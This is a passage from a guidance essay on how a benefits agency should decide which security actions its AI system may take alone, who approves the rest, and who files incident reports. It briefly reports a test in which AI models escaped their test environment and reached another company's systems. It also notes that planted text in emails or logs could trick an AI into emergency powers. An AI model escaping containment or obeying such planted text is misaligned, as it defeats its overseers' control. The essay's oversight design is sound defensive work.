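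Some of these grades depend on local details. Adding logging is Low only if the server has room for the logs and they don't collect personal data the SOC should not hold. The caseworker's account scores Medium for effect on the service because she cannot simply borrow a spare machine, so her claimants wait. The office segment scores Medium for safety because desk telephones and panic buttons may use the same network as the computers. Shutting down the payment service scores Medium for safety because a claimant may run out of money for food or medicine if the emergency payments also fail. The service owner is more likely than the SOC to know these details and should supply the grade for effect on the service.

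An agency can sometimes lower a grade by changing the action. *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents*, a checklist from the same practitioner's site, suggests having an AI system disable unused firewall rules instead of deleting them, because disabled rules can be switched back on. Similarly, if a technician copies the laptop's memory and disk before the wipe, the evidence survives and the overall grade falls to Medium. The checklist treats disabling an account as a change that the AI can undo by itself. That is mostly right for a caseworker's account, although re-enabling it does not restore the appointments she missed that morning.

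### What official guidance asks

The six-agency guide similarly advises organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require a person's approval before any high-impact action. Its examples of actions where an error would have serious consequences are resetting systems, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. An agent's request to delete logs or audit records should wait until a person has reviewed it.

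The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also say that system designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, and should not delegate that decision to the AI system. This rules out a design in which the model assesses each isolation and requests approval only when it rates the impact as high. If the model were wrong about what a server does, it would also be wrong about whether to request approval. The guide allows either the supplier or the agency to decide which actions need approval, but a supplier cannot know which laptop an agency uses to prepare its payment file. An agency that accepts the default settings therefore leaves the decision to a supplier that lacks the information to make it.

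Elsewhere, the guide is stricter and recommends using agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out most SOC work, since even a log search can expose personal data. However, the guide covers agents across all organisations and jobs, and it concentrates on those built on large language models. It barely addresses older tools without such a model, such as one that isolates a laptop whenever it detects known password-stealing malware. Such a tool can still isolate a healthy machine, so the agency should grade its actions in the same way.

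The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice on 24 July, after a test in which OpenAI's models left their intended test environment and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had deliberately left its usual safeguards off for the test. The directorate still expects agentic AI to become a powerful aid to defenders. It advises organisations to begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and give the systems more autonomy only as confidence grows. It recommends human approval for "high-impact or sensitive actions" and wants people to be able to review and, where necessary, reverse what an AI system has done.

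### Whether "state-changing" and "reversible" conflict

*Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* requires a person to approve state-changing actions, but it is unclear whether an agency's advance approval to isolate a laptop is enough. The guidance also requires autonomous actions to be narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible, which helps to answer this.

The condition that autonomous actions be reversible makes sense only if some of those actions change something. If every state-changing action needed a person's approval at the time, the AI system could act alone only when it changed nothing, such as when searching a log, and there would be nothing to reverse.

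Other parts of the guidance support this reading. The recovery passage allows AI to trigger automated steps that return affected machines to a trusted state, but calls for human approval of destructive or irreversible changes, such as restoring a system or rolling back data. The passage on technical limits covers high-impact or irreversible actions. Neither *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* nor the July notice makes approval depend on whether an action changes a system's state.

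For a narrow and reversible action, the official's signature on the standing authority is therefore best read as the human approval. However, "human in the loop" normally means that a person approves each action as it arises, and an auditor could reasonably insist on that meaning. The agency should record its interpretation beside the entry for laptop isolation, so that anyone who disagrees can object before an incident.

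Isolating a laptop is reversible in that its connection can be restored, but some effects of the time offline cannot be undone. If a caseworker is cut off halfway through a call with a claimant in crisis, releasing the laptop an hour later does not restore the call. For one ordinary laptop, that loss is usually small enough to accept, provided that someone on shift can release it. Isolating two hundred laptops, or the only laptop that can send the payment file, is no longer narrowly scoped, so the AI system should wait for approval.

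### The NCSC's test of riskiness

On 21 September 2026, the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *One does not simply defend agentically*, in which Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders cannot use AI in the way attackers can. An attacker's problems are largely technical, which suits automation. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports Chismon's explanation that an exploit either works or does not, so an automated tool gets immediate feedback. Defenders often have no such feedback. They also act on the live systems they are trying to protect, where a bad patch can take down remote access and a bad firewall rule can stop part of the business.

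The post offers a framework for judging how risky it is to automate a defensive action. Martin lists five criteria: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Reach and reversibility match the columns above. Impact and criticality both relate to the effect on the public service, since a short interruption to a critical system may matter more than a long one to a minor system. The framework has no separate criterion for evidence or physical safety, so an agency that relies on it alone might overlook the evidence lost by wiping a laptop.

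Predictability is a useful addition because it affects how far anyone can trust the other grades. An administrator who isolates a staff laptop knows fairly well what will happen. If she disables an old account used by a program, she may not know what depends on it until something stops working. An agency can raise an action's grade whenever nobody can say with confidence what the action would affect, and lower it once somebody has found out.

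According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the lowest-risk actions under the framework often involve advising a person without touching a system directly, such as summarising threat reports for analysts. Starting with such actions is sensible for a first deployment, but they offer little help with the laptop at two in the morning, when the only analyst on shift may be too busy with another alert to read the advice.

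Chismon acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy. One unsolved problem is how to prove that an action graded low-risk really is. According to ITPro, two of his research questions are whether AI could analyse traffic logs to show that an organisation knows every route by which its clients connect, and whether AI could take apart a piece of software and identify every network call the software could ever make.

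Both questions matter to a benefits agency. Suppose the AI system proposes to block a connection that has carried no traffic for eleven months. The connection appears unused in every record available to the SOC, but it might carry the file that raises benefit rates once a year. The agency would discover the mistake when the new rates failed to arrive. More months of logs would reduce that risk but could not rule out a rarer use. To rule that out, the SOC would need to know everything the connected software can do, which is the subject of the second question.

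Some actions can still be safe enough to automate. A SOC has isolated laptops many times and seen the results, which are good evidence, though not proof. The NCSC's admission matters more for actions that the SOC has rarely or never taken, for which a Low grade is mostly a guess.

### A catalogue of safe actions for industrial systems

Some government bodies run water pumps, prison doors or hospital equipment as well as office computers. The machinery that controls physical processes is called operational technology. Some of the grades above are reversed for it, because automatic isolation that is unremarkable in an office can be a hazard in a plant. Ghanem (2026), in *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks*, notes that active scanning can destabilise old controllers, deep inspection of traffic adds delay, and blocking one suspicious connection may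 halt production.

Ghanem proposes an AI system that recommends changes to a plant's defences and a separate governance layer that decides whether they go ahead. That layer includes a safe-action catalogue, a safety check, approval rules and a way to roll changes back. The catalogue starts from controls the site already trusts. Engineers document the risks, match them to known attack techniques and then to controls, and separate the controls that must always stay on from those that can safely vary in strength. The variable controls become the actions open to the AI system.

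Most of the responses he describes are mild. The system might record more traffic around engineering computers, require a further login check from outside maintenance staff, compare commands to the controllers with approved change tickets, or plant decoy files to see who opens them. In his scenario, an engineer enters her password on a fake website and someone later logs in at an odd hour. The system responds with extra login checks and session recording, neither of which affects production. When engineering software starts running on a computer with no maintenance scheduled, the system adds decoys and closer checks. It proposes restricting commands or cutting off a non-critical part of the network only if the evidence becomes stronger, and an operator must approve either step.

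If a proposal fails the safety check, the system falls back on a designated safe action, such as leaving the defences unchanged or only increasing passive monitoring. An office SOC could borrow this by pairing each Medium or High action with a milder one that needs no approval. For example, while the duty manager decides whether to isolate an office's network segment, the AI system could add logging and isolate the one laptop that triggered the alert.

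Ghanem tested the approach on a simulated factory with 74 devices and 1,000 attacks. Attackers reached the industrial process in 24.7% of attacks against the factory's existing defences, 7.1% against defences that tightened at fixed thresholds, and 3.3% against his system. All versions obeyed the same hard limits: no active scanning of fragile controllers, no changes to safety logic, and no blocking of critical traffic without approval. Because no version ran without these limits, the experiment does not measure how much harm they prevent. It does suggest that an AI system confined to cautious actions can still stop many attacks, at least in a simulation its designer built.

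### Why a confidence score cannot settle the grade

Real attacks are rare compared with ordinary events, so most alerts from even an accurate detector are false alarms. Many detection tools attach a score to each alert, but a high score alone does not justify letting the AI system take every kind of action.

Take 100,000 events, of which 100 belong to real attacks, or 1 in 1,000. The detector catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It therefore raises 99 correct alerts. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless events. Of its 1,098 alerts, only 99 are right:

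99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 9%

Although the detector catches 99% of attacks, the AI system would isolate about ten healthy laptops for every infected one if it isolated a different laptop for each alert.

The result depends heavily on how common attacks are and how often the detector flags harmless events. In every row below, the detector catches 99% of attacks.

| Real attacks among events | Harmless events wrongly flagged | Alerts that are right |
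|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 92% |

The bottom row might describe a server that an attacker has already broken into. On that server, the detector that is nearly always wrong on a quiet night is nearly always right, with the same settings. A score that does not account for these conditions can be badly misleading. To find out what a score of 97% means, an agency has to collect past alerts with that score from its own network and count how many were real.

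Suppose the score passes that test and 97 in 100 such alerts are real. The other three are false, and the score does not measure the harm of acting on them. Wrongly isolating three laptops means that three people each lose about an hour, while wrongly isolating the payment service three times stops payments to claimants each time. *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents* therefore recommends requiring approval "however sure the AI sounds" for actions that have wide reach or cannot be quickly reversed. The score can still help to decide whether to take an action that the table already allows, or how urgently to wake the duty manager.

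The number of alerts matters even when the grade is low. If the 999 false alarms in the example each take up an hour of a staff member's time, the agency loses about 130 working days. This is another reason to limit how many laptops the system may isolate in an hour.

Attackers can also affect the numbers on purpose. As Ghanem notes, a control that always triggers at the same threshold reveals that threshold to anyone who probes it. An attacker who learns that a certain pattern of failed logins disables an account could reproduce the pattern against every manager in the department, and the agency's defences would lock them all out. The detector would correctly report hostile activity with high confidence, but disabling the accounts would still be the wrong response.

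### When security tools have taken healthy machines offline

Figures on wrongful isolation would help an agency check its grades. Neither Australian guide documents a case with the number of machines and the time to restore them, and the mistakes Chismon describes are illustrations. Two well-known failures of security software are similar enough to be useful, although neither involved an AI system choosing which machines to isolate.

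In April 2010, an update to McAfee's antivirus software mistook a core Windows file for a virus and quarantined it. Affected computers restarted repeatedly or lost their network connections. The Associated Press reported that 8,000 of the 25,000 computers at the University of Michigan's medical school crashed, and that hospitals in Rhode Island turned away emergency patients without traumatic injuries. McAfee withdrew the update within hours, but computers without a network connection could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair many by hand. Quarantining the file was a containment action against healthy machines, and it had much the same effect as isolating them.

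In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but recovery was still incomplete six days later, when the company said that about 97% of its Windows sensors were back online. The incident shows how long recovery can take, although the update was not a response to a suspected attack. An agency that graded this action by how quickly someone could withdraw the instruction would have wrongly classed it as easy to reverse.

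An agency should grade the reach of an automated action by the largest number of machines it could affect before a person or a software limit stops it. A tired analyst who misreads an alert will probably isolate one wrong laptop, perhaps two, but software applying a wrong rule can repeat the mistake on every matching machine within minutes, before anyone has complained about the first. If a rule covers every staff laptop and has no such limit, its grade should reflect all of them.

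The two failures were exceptional, so they are a poor guide to how often a tool isolates a single healthy laptop. A SOC can usually work that out from its own records by counting the isolations that analysts later marked as false alarms. It should also measure how long each person was offline. If the table is based on less than an hour offline but the recorded average is five hours, the entry for isolating a laptop should move from Low to Medium until the SOC can reconnect people faster.

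## Writing the decision table

Once an agency has graded its response actions, it knows how much harm each mistake would do, but the shift analyst still needs to know whom to call at three in the morning and what to do if nobody answers. The decision table has to include both. It should fit on one page because the analyst will be reading it in a hurry.

### Why a RACI chart is not enough

Many organisations already have a RACI chart, which lists tasks and marks each role as responsible (does the work), accountable (answers for the result), consulted (gives a view) or informed (hears about it). For shutting down a payment system, a chart might mark the SOC as responsible, the CISO as accountable, the director of payments as consulted and the chief executive as informed.

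At 3 a.m. an analyst sees an attacker inside the payment system. The chart lists the SOC as responsible, so perhaps she can shut the system down herself. It lists the CISO as accountable, which could mean that he must agree first, or only that he will have to explain the shutdown later. She must also consult the director of payments, who is asleep. The chart doesn't specify how long she should keep ringing, or whether she may go ahead if the director answers and objects.

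Tallyfy's *Authorization matrix template with real examples* makes the same distinction. A RACI chart shows who takes part in a task, whereas an authorisation matrix sets out who may approve what, up to which threshold, and what happens when that person is unavailable. Tallyfy sells workflow software and so has an interest in criticising charts, but the distinction is sound. An agency could define "accountable" as "must approve" and add time limits and alternates to its RACI chart, but the result would be most of a decision table. RACI charts work better for slower jobs, such as writing up an incident, where people have time to settle disagreements.

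### From graded actions to rows

The grades provide a first draft of the table. The AI system may take most Low actions alone, under standing authority. A Medium action needs approval from one person who is on shift or on call. For a High action, a senior official decides, and the AI system only gathers evidence and makes a recommendation. Actions with identical cells can then share a row, which might reduce forty graded actions to eight or ten rows.

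| Column | What goes in it |
|---|---|
| Action | One command on one kind of system |
| Conditions | Evidence the analyst can see on her screen, and any limit on numbers |
| AI system alone | What it may do without asking, often something milder than the action itself |
| Authoriser | The role that may order the action |
| Alternate | The next role to ring, and what happens if nobody answers |
| Veto | Who may stop the action, and when that right lapses |
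| Reversal | Who may undo the action, at any hour |
| Longest duration | When somebody must renew the action or end it |
| Who is told | The people who lose access and those who must cover for them |

The conditions are the hardest part of the table to write. They should describe something the analyst can check, such as "security software has detected password theft", rather than "a serious threat", which leaves her to decide what counts as serious. The data can matter as much as the command. EDUCAUSE's *Information Security Approval Matrix* (2023), a conference session on security approvals in American universities, listed 18 things that people ask security offices to do, such as viewing, exporting, disabling and blocking. It noted that the right approver varies with the type and sensitivity of the data. Copying the disk of a laptop from the legal department may therefore need a different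 authoriser from copying a caseworker's. A one-page table has room for only a few such distinctions, so it should include those that change whom the analyst rings.

The authoriser must have the power to give the order, and somebody in that role must be reachable at every hour. A simple check is to read each row as if it were 3 a.m. on a public holiday and ring the numbers listed. The CISO can then sign the rows within her delegated authority, and the agency head signs the rest. MITRE wants executives to sign the SOC's authorities partly because their signatures help the SOC win cooperation from other teams. A director woken at night is more likely to accept an isolation if his chief executive has signed the page that allows it.

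### An invented agency and its table

This example uses a benefits agency with 2,000 staff. From 8 p.m. to 8 a.m., a contractor runs its SOC with two analysts, who may act only within ranges that agency officials have set. An agency duty manager and an incident commander, the senior official who directs the response to a serious attack, are on call each night. The agency runs an identity service that checks passwords for its own staff and those of a neighbouring housing agency. Its payment system sends a file to the banks at 5 a.m.

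For three months the AI system recommended laptop isolations but did not carry them out, and the analysts who checked its recommendations found very few mistakes. The CISO then allowed it to isolate staff laptops by itself.

| Action | Conditions | AI system alone | Authoriser | Alternate, then default | Veto | Reversal | Longest duration | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a staff laptop | Password theft or known malware detected | Isolates up to five an hour | CISO, in advance | Shift analyst, case by case, from the sixth laptop or if the AI system is down | None | Shift analyst | 4 hours | User; duty manager at 8 a.m. |
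| Isolate an executive's laptop | Same as for a staff laptop | Adds logging | Duty manager | Incident commander; isolate after 10 minutes | None | Duty manager | 4 hours | Executive, by telephone |
| Disable a caseworker's account | Login from an unknown device after a password-theft alert | Ends open sessions | Shift analyst | Second analyst; one is always on shift | None | Shift analyst | 8 hours | Caseworker; team leader |
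| Disable a privileged account | Account changes security settings without an approved request | Ends open sessions | Duty manager | Incident commander; disable after 10 minutes if another administrator can log in | None | Incident commander | 12 hours | Account holder, by telephone; head of IT |
| Isolate an office's network segment | Three or more infected machines | Isolates staff laptops, within the limit of five | Duty manager | Incident commander; isolate after 20 minutes | Director of claims, within 15 minutes | Duty manager | 4 hours | Office manager |
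| Wipe and rebuild a laptop | Infection confirmed; memory and disk copied | Keeps the laptop isolated until the 4-hour limit | Duty manager | Head of IT; wait | Lead investigator, until the copies pass a check | Nobody | Permanent | User |
| Take the shared identity service offline | Attacker can create or alter accounts | Adds logging | Incident commander | CISO; after 20 minutes the duty manager cuts only the housing agency's link | None | Incident commander, after consulting the housing agency | 2 hours | Housing agency's emergency contact; both chief executives |
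| Shut down the payment system | Attacker can alter payments | Adds logging; prepares the evidence | Incident commander and director of payments together | CISO and deputy director of payments; then the chief executive; otherwise wait | Either authoriser's refusal stands | The same two officials | 4 hours | Chief executive; banks; claimants' helpline |
| Anything not listed | Serious harm likely before morning | Gathers evidence | Incident commander | CISO; then the emergency rule | Service owner, within 15 minutes | Incident commander | 2 hours | CISO; service owner |

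An executive's laptop has its own row in the table because the executive may be running the response to another emergency, and the duty manager is more likely than the AI system to know that. Isolating it is technically the same as isolating a caseworker's laptop, and an attacker would probably rather have the executive's. The row is also there because a contractor's analyst may hesitate to cut off the chief executive, and a written default of isolating after ten minutes makes it much easier to go ahead. The executive cannot veto the isolation, because a message from the executive's account asking to stay connected could come from the attacker.

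Leaving a suspect privileged account active is dangerous because it can change other people's access or the settings of whole systems. But disabling the only working privileged account could lock out the people who have to repair the damage, so another administrator must be able to log in. The account holder also cannot authorise its reactivation. If the duty manager holds the suspect account, the decision goes straight to the incident commander.

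The longest duration is a deadline for someone to decide. If isolation ended automatically after four hours, even an infected laptop would return to the network unchecked, but if it continued automatically, the limit would be meaningless. The agency's software therefore alerts the shift analyst after three hours so that she can renew the isolation or release the laptop. If she does neither, the laptop regains access to email only. An infected laptop could still do some harm through email, but it could not reach the file servers.

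### When nobody answers

If nobody answers, the SOC can isolate the system anyway, wait, or ring the next person on the list. That person may not answer either, so every list has to end with an instruction either to isolate the system or to wait.

Acting is the better default when a mistake is easy to undo and waiting could let the attack spread, as with the executive's laptop. Waiting is the better default for a wipe, because the laptop is already isolated and wiping it would permanently delete its files. The default for an office segment is harder to choose. The agency has chosen to isolate it after twenty minutes, but it should do so only where the desk telephones and panic buttons run on a separate network. Where they share the network, that office needs its own row with waiting as the default.

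The agency also waits before shutting down the payment system, because a shutdown would certainly delay payments, while the attack may not affect them. But if the attacker has changed claimants' bank details, the 5 a.m. file could send money to accounts from which the agency may never recover it. Holding the file until 4.45 is a milder action that would not delay payments, so the agency could add a row to the table that lets the incident commander do this alone, and use the time to find the director of payments.

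Contractors have their own default rules for who authorises a response. Sophos' *MDR threat response* describes three modes for its managed detection and response service, in which Sophos staff monitor a customer's systems. In "Notify Only" mode, staff report what they see but cannot contain threats. In "Collaborate" mode, they investigate but need written authorisation before they respond. In "Authorize" mode, they contain the threat and tell the customer afterwards. Customers who choose "Collaborate" can tick a box that lets staff act as they would in "Authorize" mode if they have telephoned every contact on the customer's list and none has acknowledged.

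A customer in "Collaborate" mode who leaves that box empty has chosen to wait, perhaps without realising it. Ticking it gives a contractor power over the agency's systems, so the person who ticks it needs the authority to grant that power. A long contact list also delays when the team may act. The customer picks one mode, but the benefits agency wants different defaults for laptops and payments, so the contract or the system permissions must specify the differences. Sophos lets customers put sensitive devices in a separate group and switch off its remote access to them. An agency relying on this for its payment servers should check whether it also prevents Sophos from isolating them.

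Senior officials should choose these defaults, because they will have to defend the results. Sasha Slankamenac of the technology company Dariel told IT-Online that leaders need to name the processes that must not be interrupted, and those where an AI system may act at once even if "maybe one or two percent" of its actions are wrong. He offers no data for that figure, and the true rate on a quiet network could be many times higher. Officials should see their own SOC's error rate before they sign.

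### Whether a service owner's veto expires

Whatever its heading, the row describes an approval chain if the director of claims can block an office's isolation by not answering, because he is then in effect a second authoriser. It describes a delegation scheme if his veto lapses after fifteen minutes, because the isolation can then go ahead without his answer.

The service owner's veto should lapse after fifteen minutes for most Medium actions. That is enough time for him to explain by telephone which claimants an isolation would hurt, but far too short if the only notice is an email to his office inbox. The fifteen minutes should start when the SOC first rings his on-call number, and can run while the duty manager considers the evidence. He can also end the wait early by saying he has no objection.

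Much of what a service owner knows does not depend on the attack, so he can veto some isolations in advance. The director of claims might veto isolating the largest office on the last day for renewing a benefit, unless the incident commander personally overrides him. Each veto needs an end date, because a forgotten one could block isolation for years. The director can still ask for reconnection after his veto expires, since half an hour into an isolation he may know that the fallback telephones have failed, which nobody could have told the duty manager at the start.

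Either official can refuse to isolate the payment system, and that refusal stands. Isolating the system or leaving it running could each cause great harm, so the agency wants the person who understands the attack and the person who understands the payments to agree. It should record each refusal and the reason for it, because refusing is a decision to keep the system running while an attacker is inside it.

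### Systems shared with another agency

If the benefits agency takes its identity service offline, housing officers in the other agency cannot log in, even though nobody there had a say in the decision. The two agencies could require joint approval, but then the response to an attack on one would have to wait for the other to agree.

NIST's *Security Guide for Interconnecting Information Technology Systems* set out a workable rule for emergency disconnection in 2002. The system owner decides, after consulting technical staff and senior management. If the owner is unavailable, a staff member chosen in advance may authorise it under written criteria. Whoever decides must immediately notify the other organisation's emergency contact by telephone or other verbal means and get confirmation. Written notice follows, for example within five days, and explains what happened and why disconnection was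 necessary. The guide's sample agreement lets either side end the connection without the usual 30 days' notice if a security incident needs an immediate response.

In 2021 NIST's *Managing the Security of Information Exchanges* replaced that guide. It recommends that agreements between organisations cover notification and emergency termination, and that each side tell the other when its primary or alternate emergency contacts change. The older guide is still useful for its detail on who may act when the owner cannot be found.

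The benefits agency's table follows that approach. The duty manager, chosen in advance, may cut only the housing agency's link, so her decision does not lock out the benefits agency's own staff. This protects the housing agency if the attacker is moving towards it, but the compromised service keeps running for everybody else, so she has to keep ringing the incident commander.

Restoring the link needs more care than cutting it. Under the 2002 guide, both organisations put countermeasures in place after an attack, and each makes a new risk assessment if the connection has been down for more than 90 days. The agreement should therefore leave reconnection to people, not to either side's AI system. It should also cover the reverse case, in which the housing agency's AI system cuts the link at 3 a.m. and the benefits agency's analysts mistake the lost connection for an attack.

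### Emergency action by someone the table does not list

Suppose ransomware starts encrypting files on a file server that has no row in the table. The incident commander and the CISO do not answer. The contractor's analyst can see more files being encrypted, and one command would isolate the server.

If the rules forbid an analyst to act when nobody with authority answers, she has to choose between breaking them and watching the damage spread. Permission to do whatever seems necessary would be worse, especially for a contractor, whose discretion the law may require the agency to limit. The agency's emergency rule therefore lets any analyst or administrator take one reversible containment action for up to an hour if damage is already spreading and nobody listed in the relevant row of the table has answered. The rule does not cover the payment system or the identity service, which have their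 own rows. The person who acts keeps ringing the listed officials and hands over to the first one who answers. The contract has to include the same rule for the contractor's analysts.

NIST's 2021 guide has a similar arrangement for exchanges of information that cannot wait for the normal process. The owner must at least document what information was exchanged, why, and who was involved, and the organisations then review it as soon as practical. The same short record would be enough for an emergency isolation. If the reviewer finds that people keep using the emergency rule for file servers, the table needs a row for them.

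The rule should apply only to people. If an AI system could use emergency powers, an attacker could trigger them just by planting text in an email or a log that made the system treat the situation as an emergency.

### Who may change the table

Any authoriser in the table should be able to narrow the AI system's authority immediately, for instance by stopping all automatic isolations after two obvious mistakes. Widening that authority should require the signature of the official who signed the row. The rules differ because an unnecessary restriction mostly causes delay, which may matter during a fast attack, whereas an unnecessary permission can let the system take healthy machines offline before anyone reviews the decision. The last row lets the incident commander allow an exception during an attack, but the exception ends with the incident.

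The SOC manager should keep the telephone numbers correct and does not need a signature to change them. Tallyfy reckons that static spreadsheets of this kind go out of date within weeks. Each version needs a date and a version number so that the contractor's night shift does not use an old copy. The AI system may suggest changes but must not be able to make them.

The table also needs to be built into the software. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for regulated SOCs in which the AI system reads the organisation's rules, contacts and playbooks from a file, but gets its permissions only from a separate record that the software checks before each action. If an attacker or a careless editor altered the file, the AI system might propose the wrong action but would gain no new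 permission to carry it out.

### Two published schemes

Fatouros and colleagues' design for banks and other financial firms sorts actions into three tiers. In Tier 1, the AI system looks things up, sorts alerts and writes summaries without approval. Tier 2 includes reversible containment, which an analyst must countersign. Tier 3 covers containment that has side effects and actions that are severe, hard to reverse, binding under regulation or felt by customers. A named person must approve these and record the reason.

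Someone has to decide which of the three tiers an action belongs to, and a table row that names the action settles this in advance. The paper's own example shows how hard the decision can be. An email that seems to impersonate a client asks for a transfer of €184,000. The AI system rates the case as medium severity with 71% confidence, and proposes to hold the payment and draft a notice to the regulator. It marks both steps as reversible and puts the case in Tier 2. But holding a genuine client's payment affects a customer, which on a literal reading belongs in Tier 3. A benefits agency would face the same doubt each time it held a claimant's money.

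In this design the main AI agent chooses the tier for each action, based on the kind of action, its severity, its reversibility and the system's confidence. That goes against the advice of the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners that people should decide which actions need approval. Fatouros and colleagues plan to test the agent's choices but have not yet done so. They would accept a score of 0.9 out of 1 for how completely and accurately the system assigns actions to each tier, averaged across the tiers. A system could reach that score and still send some Tier 3 actions to an analyst for a quick countersignature, or let them go ahead with no human approval. An agency could keep the three tiers but have ordinary software, instead of the agent, look up each action in the signed table.

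The Security Autonomy Matrix, by the security practitioner Lenny Zeltser, has a row for each workflow, such as removing phishing emails. Each row sets the AI system's freedom to read, write, send, spend and delete separately, on a five-level scale from fully manual to independent with later audits. It also lists an accountable person, the point at which a person can intervene, the remaining risk, and what would prompt a review of the decision.

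In the sample row for isolating computers, an analyst approves each isolation, and the incident response lead must approve isolating any server or more than five workstations. After three months of accurate isolations, the AI system may isolate up to five workstations per incident by itself when the evidence is strong. The benefits agency did much the same with its laptops. Under the three tiers, those isolations would still have needed a countersignature, however good the system's record.

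Zeltser also gives each grant of autonomy an end date and treats a significant change to the AI model as a reason to review the grant. The benefits agency's table has no column for either, and it should have an expiry date at the foot of the page. The matrix, however, has no separate columns for a veto deadline or a maximum duration, which the night shift needs. A large agency could use both documents, with the matrix as the CISO's record of why the AI system has its authority and the decision table kept beside the console. A small agency will probably maintain only one of them properly, and the decision table is more useful to the night shift.

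### Attacks that nobody foresaw

A short decision table reflects the attacks its writers had in mind. A new kind of attack may not meet any of its conditions, and an analyst trained to follow the rows may lose time looking for one that fits. During the Ivanti attacks of 2024, for example, a row that allowed disconnection only when Ivanti's integrity checking tool reported tampering might never have applied, because attackers could evade that tool.

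The objection is weaker than it looks because the rows list responses, not attacks. A new attack often calls for a familiar response, such as isolating a laptop or disabling an account. The conditions do go out of date, so the last row of the benefits agency's table lets the incident commander order an action that no other row covers, or one whose conditions the evidence does not meet. In the Ivanti case, she could have used that row to disconnect the devices because nobody could show that they were clean.

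The incident commander has to be a named person with a working telephone number, because analysts cannot call "senior management". MITRE wants SOC staff to have enough structure to be consistent and timely, and enough freedom to act on intuition and experience. In this agency, most of the structure applies to the analysts, while the incident commander has most of the freedom.

The default row cannot give the incident commander a power that the agency lacks, and it does not let her shut down the payment system alone, because that action has its own row. If she used the default row every week, her judgment would in effect replace the table. A new attack might also stop staff from reaching her. If the agency's telephones depend on the identity service, an attacker who disables that service also cuts her off. The night shift therefore needs the table on paper, with mobile numbers that work when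 the agency's network does not.

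## Reporting upward: who declares an incident and who must be told

The decision table shows the night shift who may isolate the caseworker's laptop, but not who else must be told about the attack. Reporting needs its own rules because its mistakes have different consequences. A wrongful isolation stops somebody's work at once, whereas a needless message to the duty manager takes a few minutes of her time. A late statutory report (a notification to an outside body that law or binding policy requires within a set time) may break the law, but an agency that reports early and is wrong usually only has to send a correction. With public statements, haste is more dangerous than delay, because a minister who has told claimants that their records are safe cannot easily take it back.

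### Four decisions after one alert

People use "escalation" for at least four decisions, and an agency should assign each one separately.

| Decision | What the AI system may do | Who decides | The worse mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise an alert inside the agency | Notify the shift analyst without asking | Anyone, including the AI system | Staying silent |
| Set the severity | Propose a rating and list the evidence | Duty manager; incident commander for the top rating | Rating it too low |
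| File a statutory report | Draft the report and track the deadline | CISO, or a deputy on call | Filing late |
| Tell ministers or the public | Assemble a timeline and draft a briefing | Chief executive; the minister's office also agrees any public statement | Saying something false |

Most alerts should go no further than the first row. Services Australia, which runs Australia's Medicare and welfare payments, had 11,413 privacy incidents in 2024–25 and 89 data breaches that it had to report by law, according to audit figures in IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*. That is roughly one reportable breach for every 128 incidents, though many of the incidents had nothing to do with hacking.

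A person should file the statutory report, even though over-reporting does little harm, because the report sends details of the agency's weaknesses outside its network and may commit the agency to a legal position. The AI system can still save time by filling in the affected machines, the accounts and the sequence of events. Where the report is due within one hour, the decision to file needs a default, as the isolation rows do. If neither the CISO nor the deputy has answered after thirty minutes, the shift analyst could send a short initial report from an approved template. A contractor's analyst can probably do this too, because she would be following set instructions, but her contract should provide for it.

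Under the Government of Canada's event management plan, a department that thinks an incident may involve personal information must notify its privacy office immediately. That office, rather than the security team, determines whether a privacy breach has occurred. An AI system that finds claimants' records among stolen files should therefore alert the privacy office and not call the incident a "breach" in its draft.

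### Who sets the severity

The severity rating determines whom the SOC alerts and sometimes whether the law requires a report. In the United States, OMB's guidance classifies any unauthorised access to the personal data of 100,000 or more people as a major incident, which the agency must report to Congress.

Suppose the attacker uses the caseworker's account to open a folder of 140,000 claimants' records on the file server. The AI system can count the records in seconds. But the logs may show only that someone listed the folder's contents, and deciding whether that counts as access to the records takes judgment. The AI system should propose "major" and show both the count and what the logs leave unclear, and an official should decide.

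The AI system can also be allowed to raise an incident's rating provisionally, so that the right people hear about the attack while the duty manager is still reviewing it. Only a person should lower a rating. The agency will sometimes wake a manager unnecessarily, but if the software lowered a rating by mistake, nobody might be alerted to a real attack.

A department's own rating may also differ from the level that central government sets. In Canada, the Treasury Board Secretariat and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security jointly decide whether an event needs a response across government. A low-impact compromise of an internal system, with no sign of spreading, stays with the department at level 1. Signs that the attacker is moving around inside the department point to level 2. The infected laptop alone would probably be level 1, and the caseworker's account logging in to the file server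 could raise it. A department should not delay its report to work out the level, because the central bodies need the report to set one.

### The deadlines and what starts them

| Rules | Report goes to | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal, all incidents | CISA | 1 hour | The agency's SOC or IT department identifies the incident |
| US federal, major incidents | Congress | 7 days | The agency has a reasonable basis to conclude that a major incident has occurred |
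| Canada, event management plan | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | 1 hour for the initial report; 24 hours for the detailed one | Detection |
| UK, government incident plan | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| UK, personal data | Data protection regulator | 72 hours | The organisation becomes aware of the breach |
| EU public administration, NIS2 | National incident response team or authority | 24 hours for an early warning; 72 hours for a notification; a final report one month after that | The body becomes aware of a significant incident |
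| Australia, personal data | None at this stage | 30 days to assess a suspected breach | The agency has grounds to suspect one |

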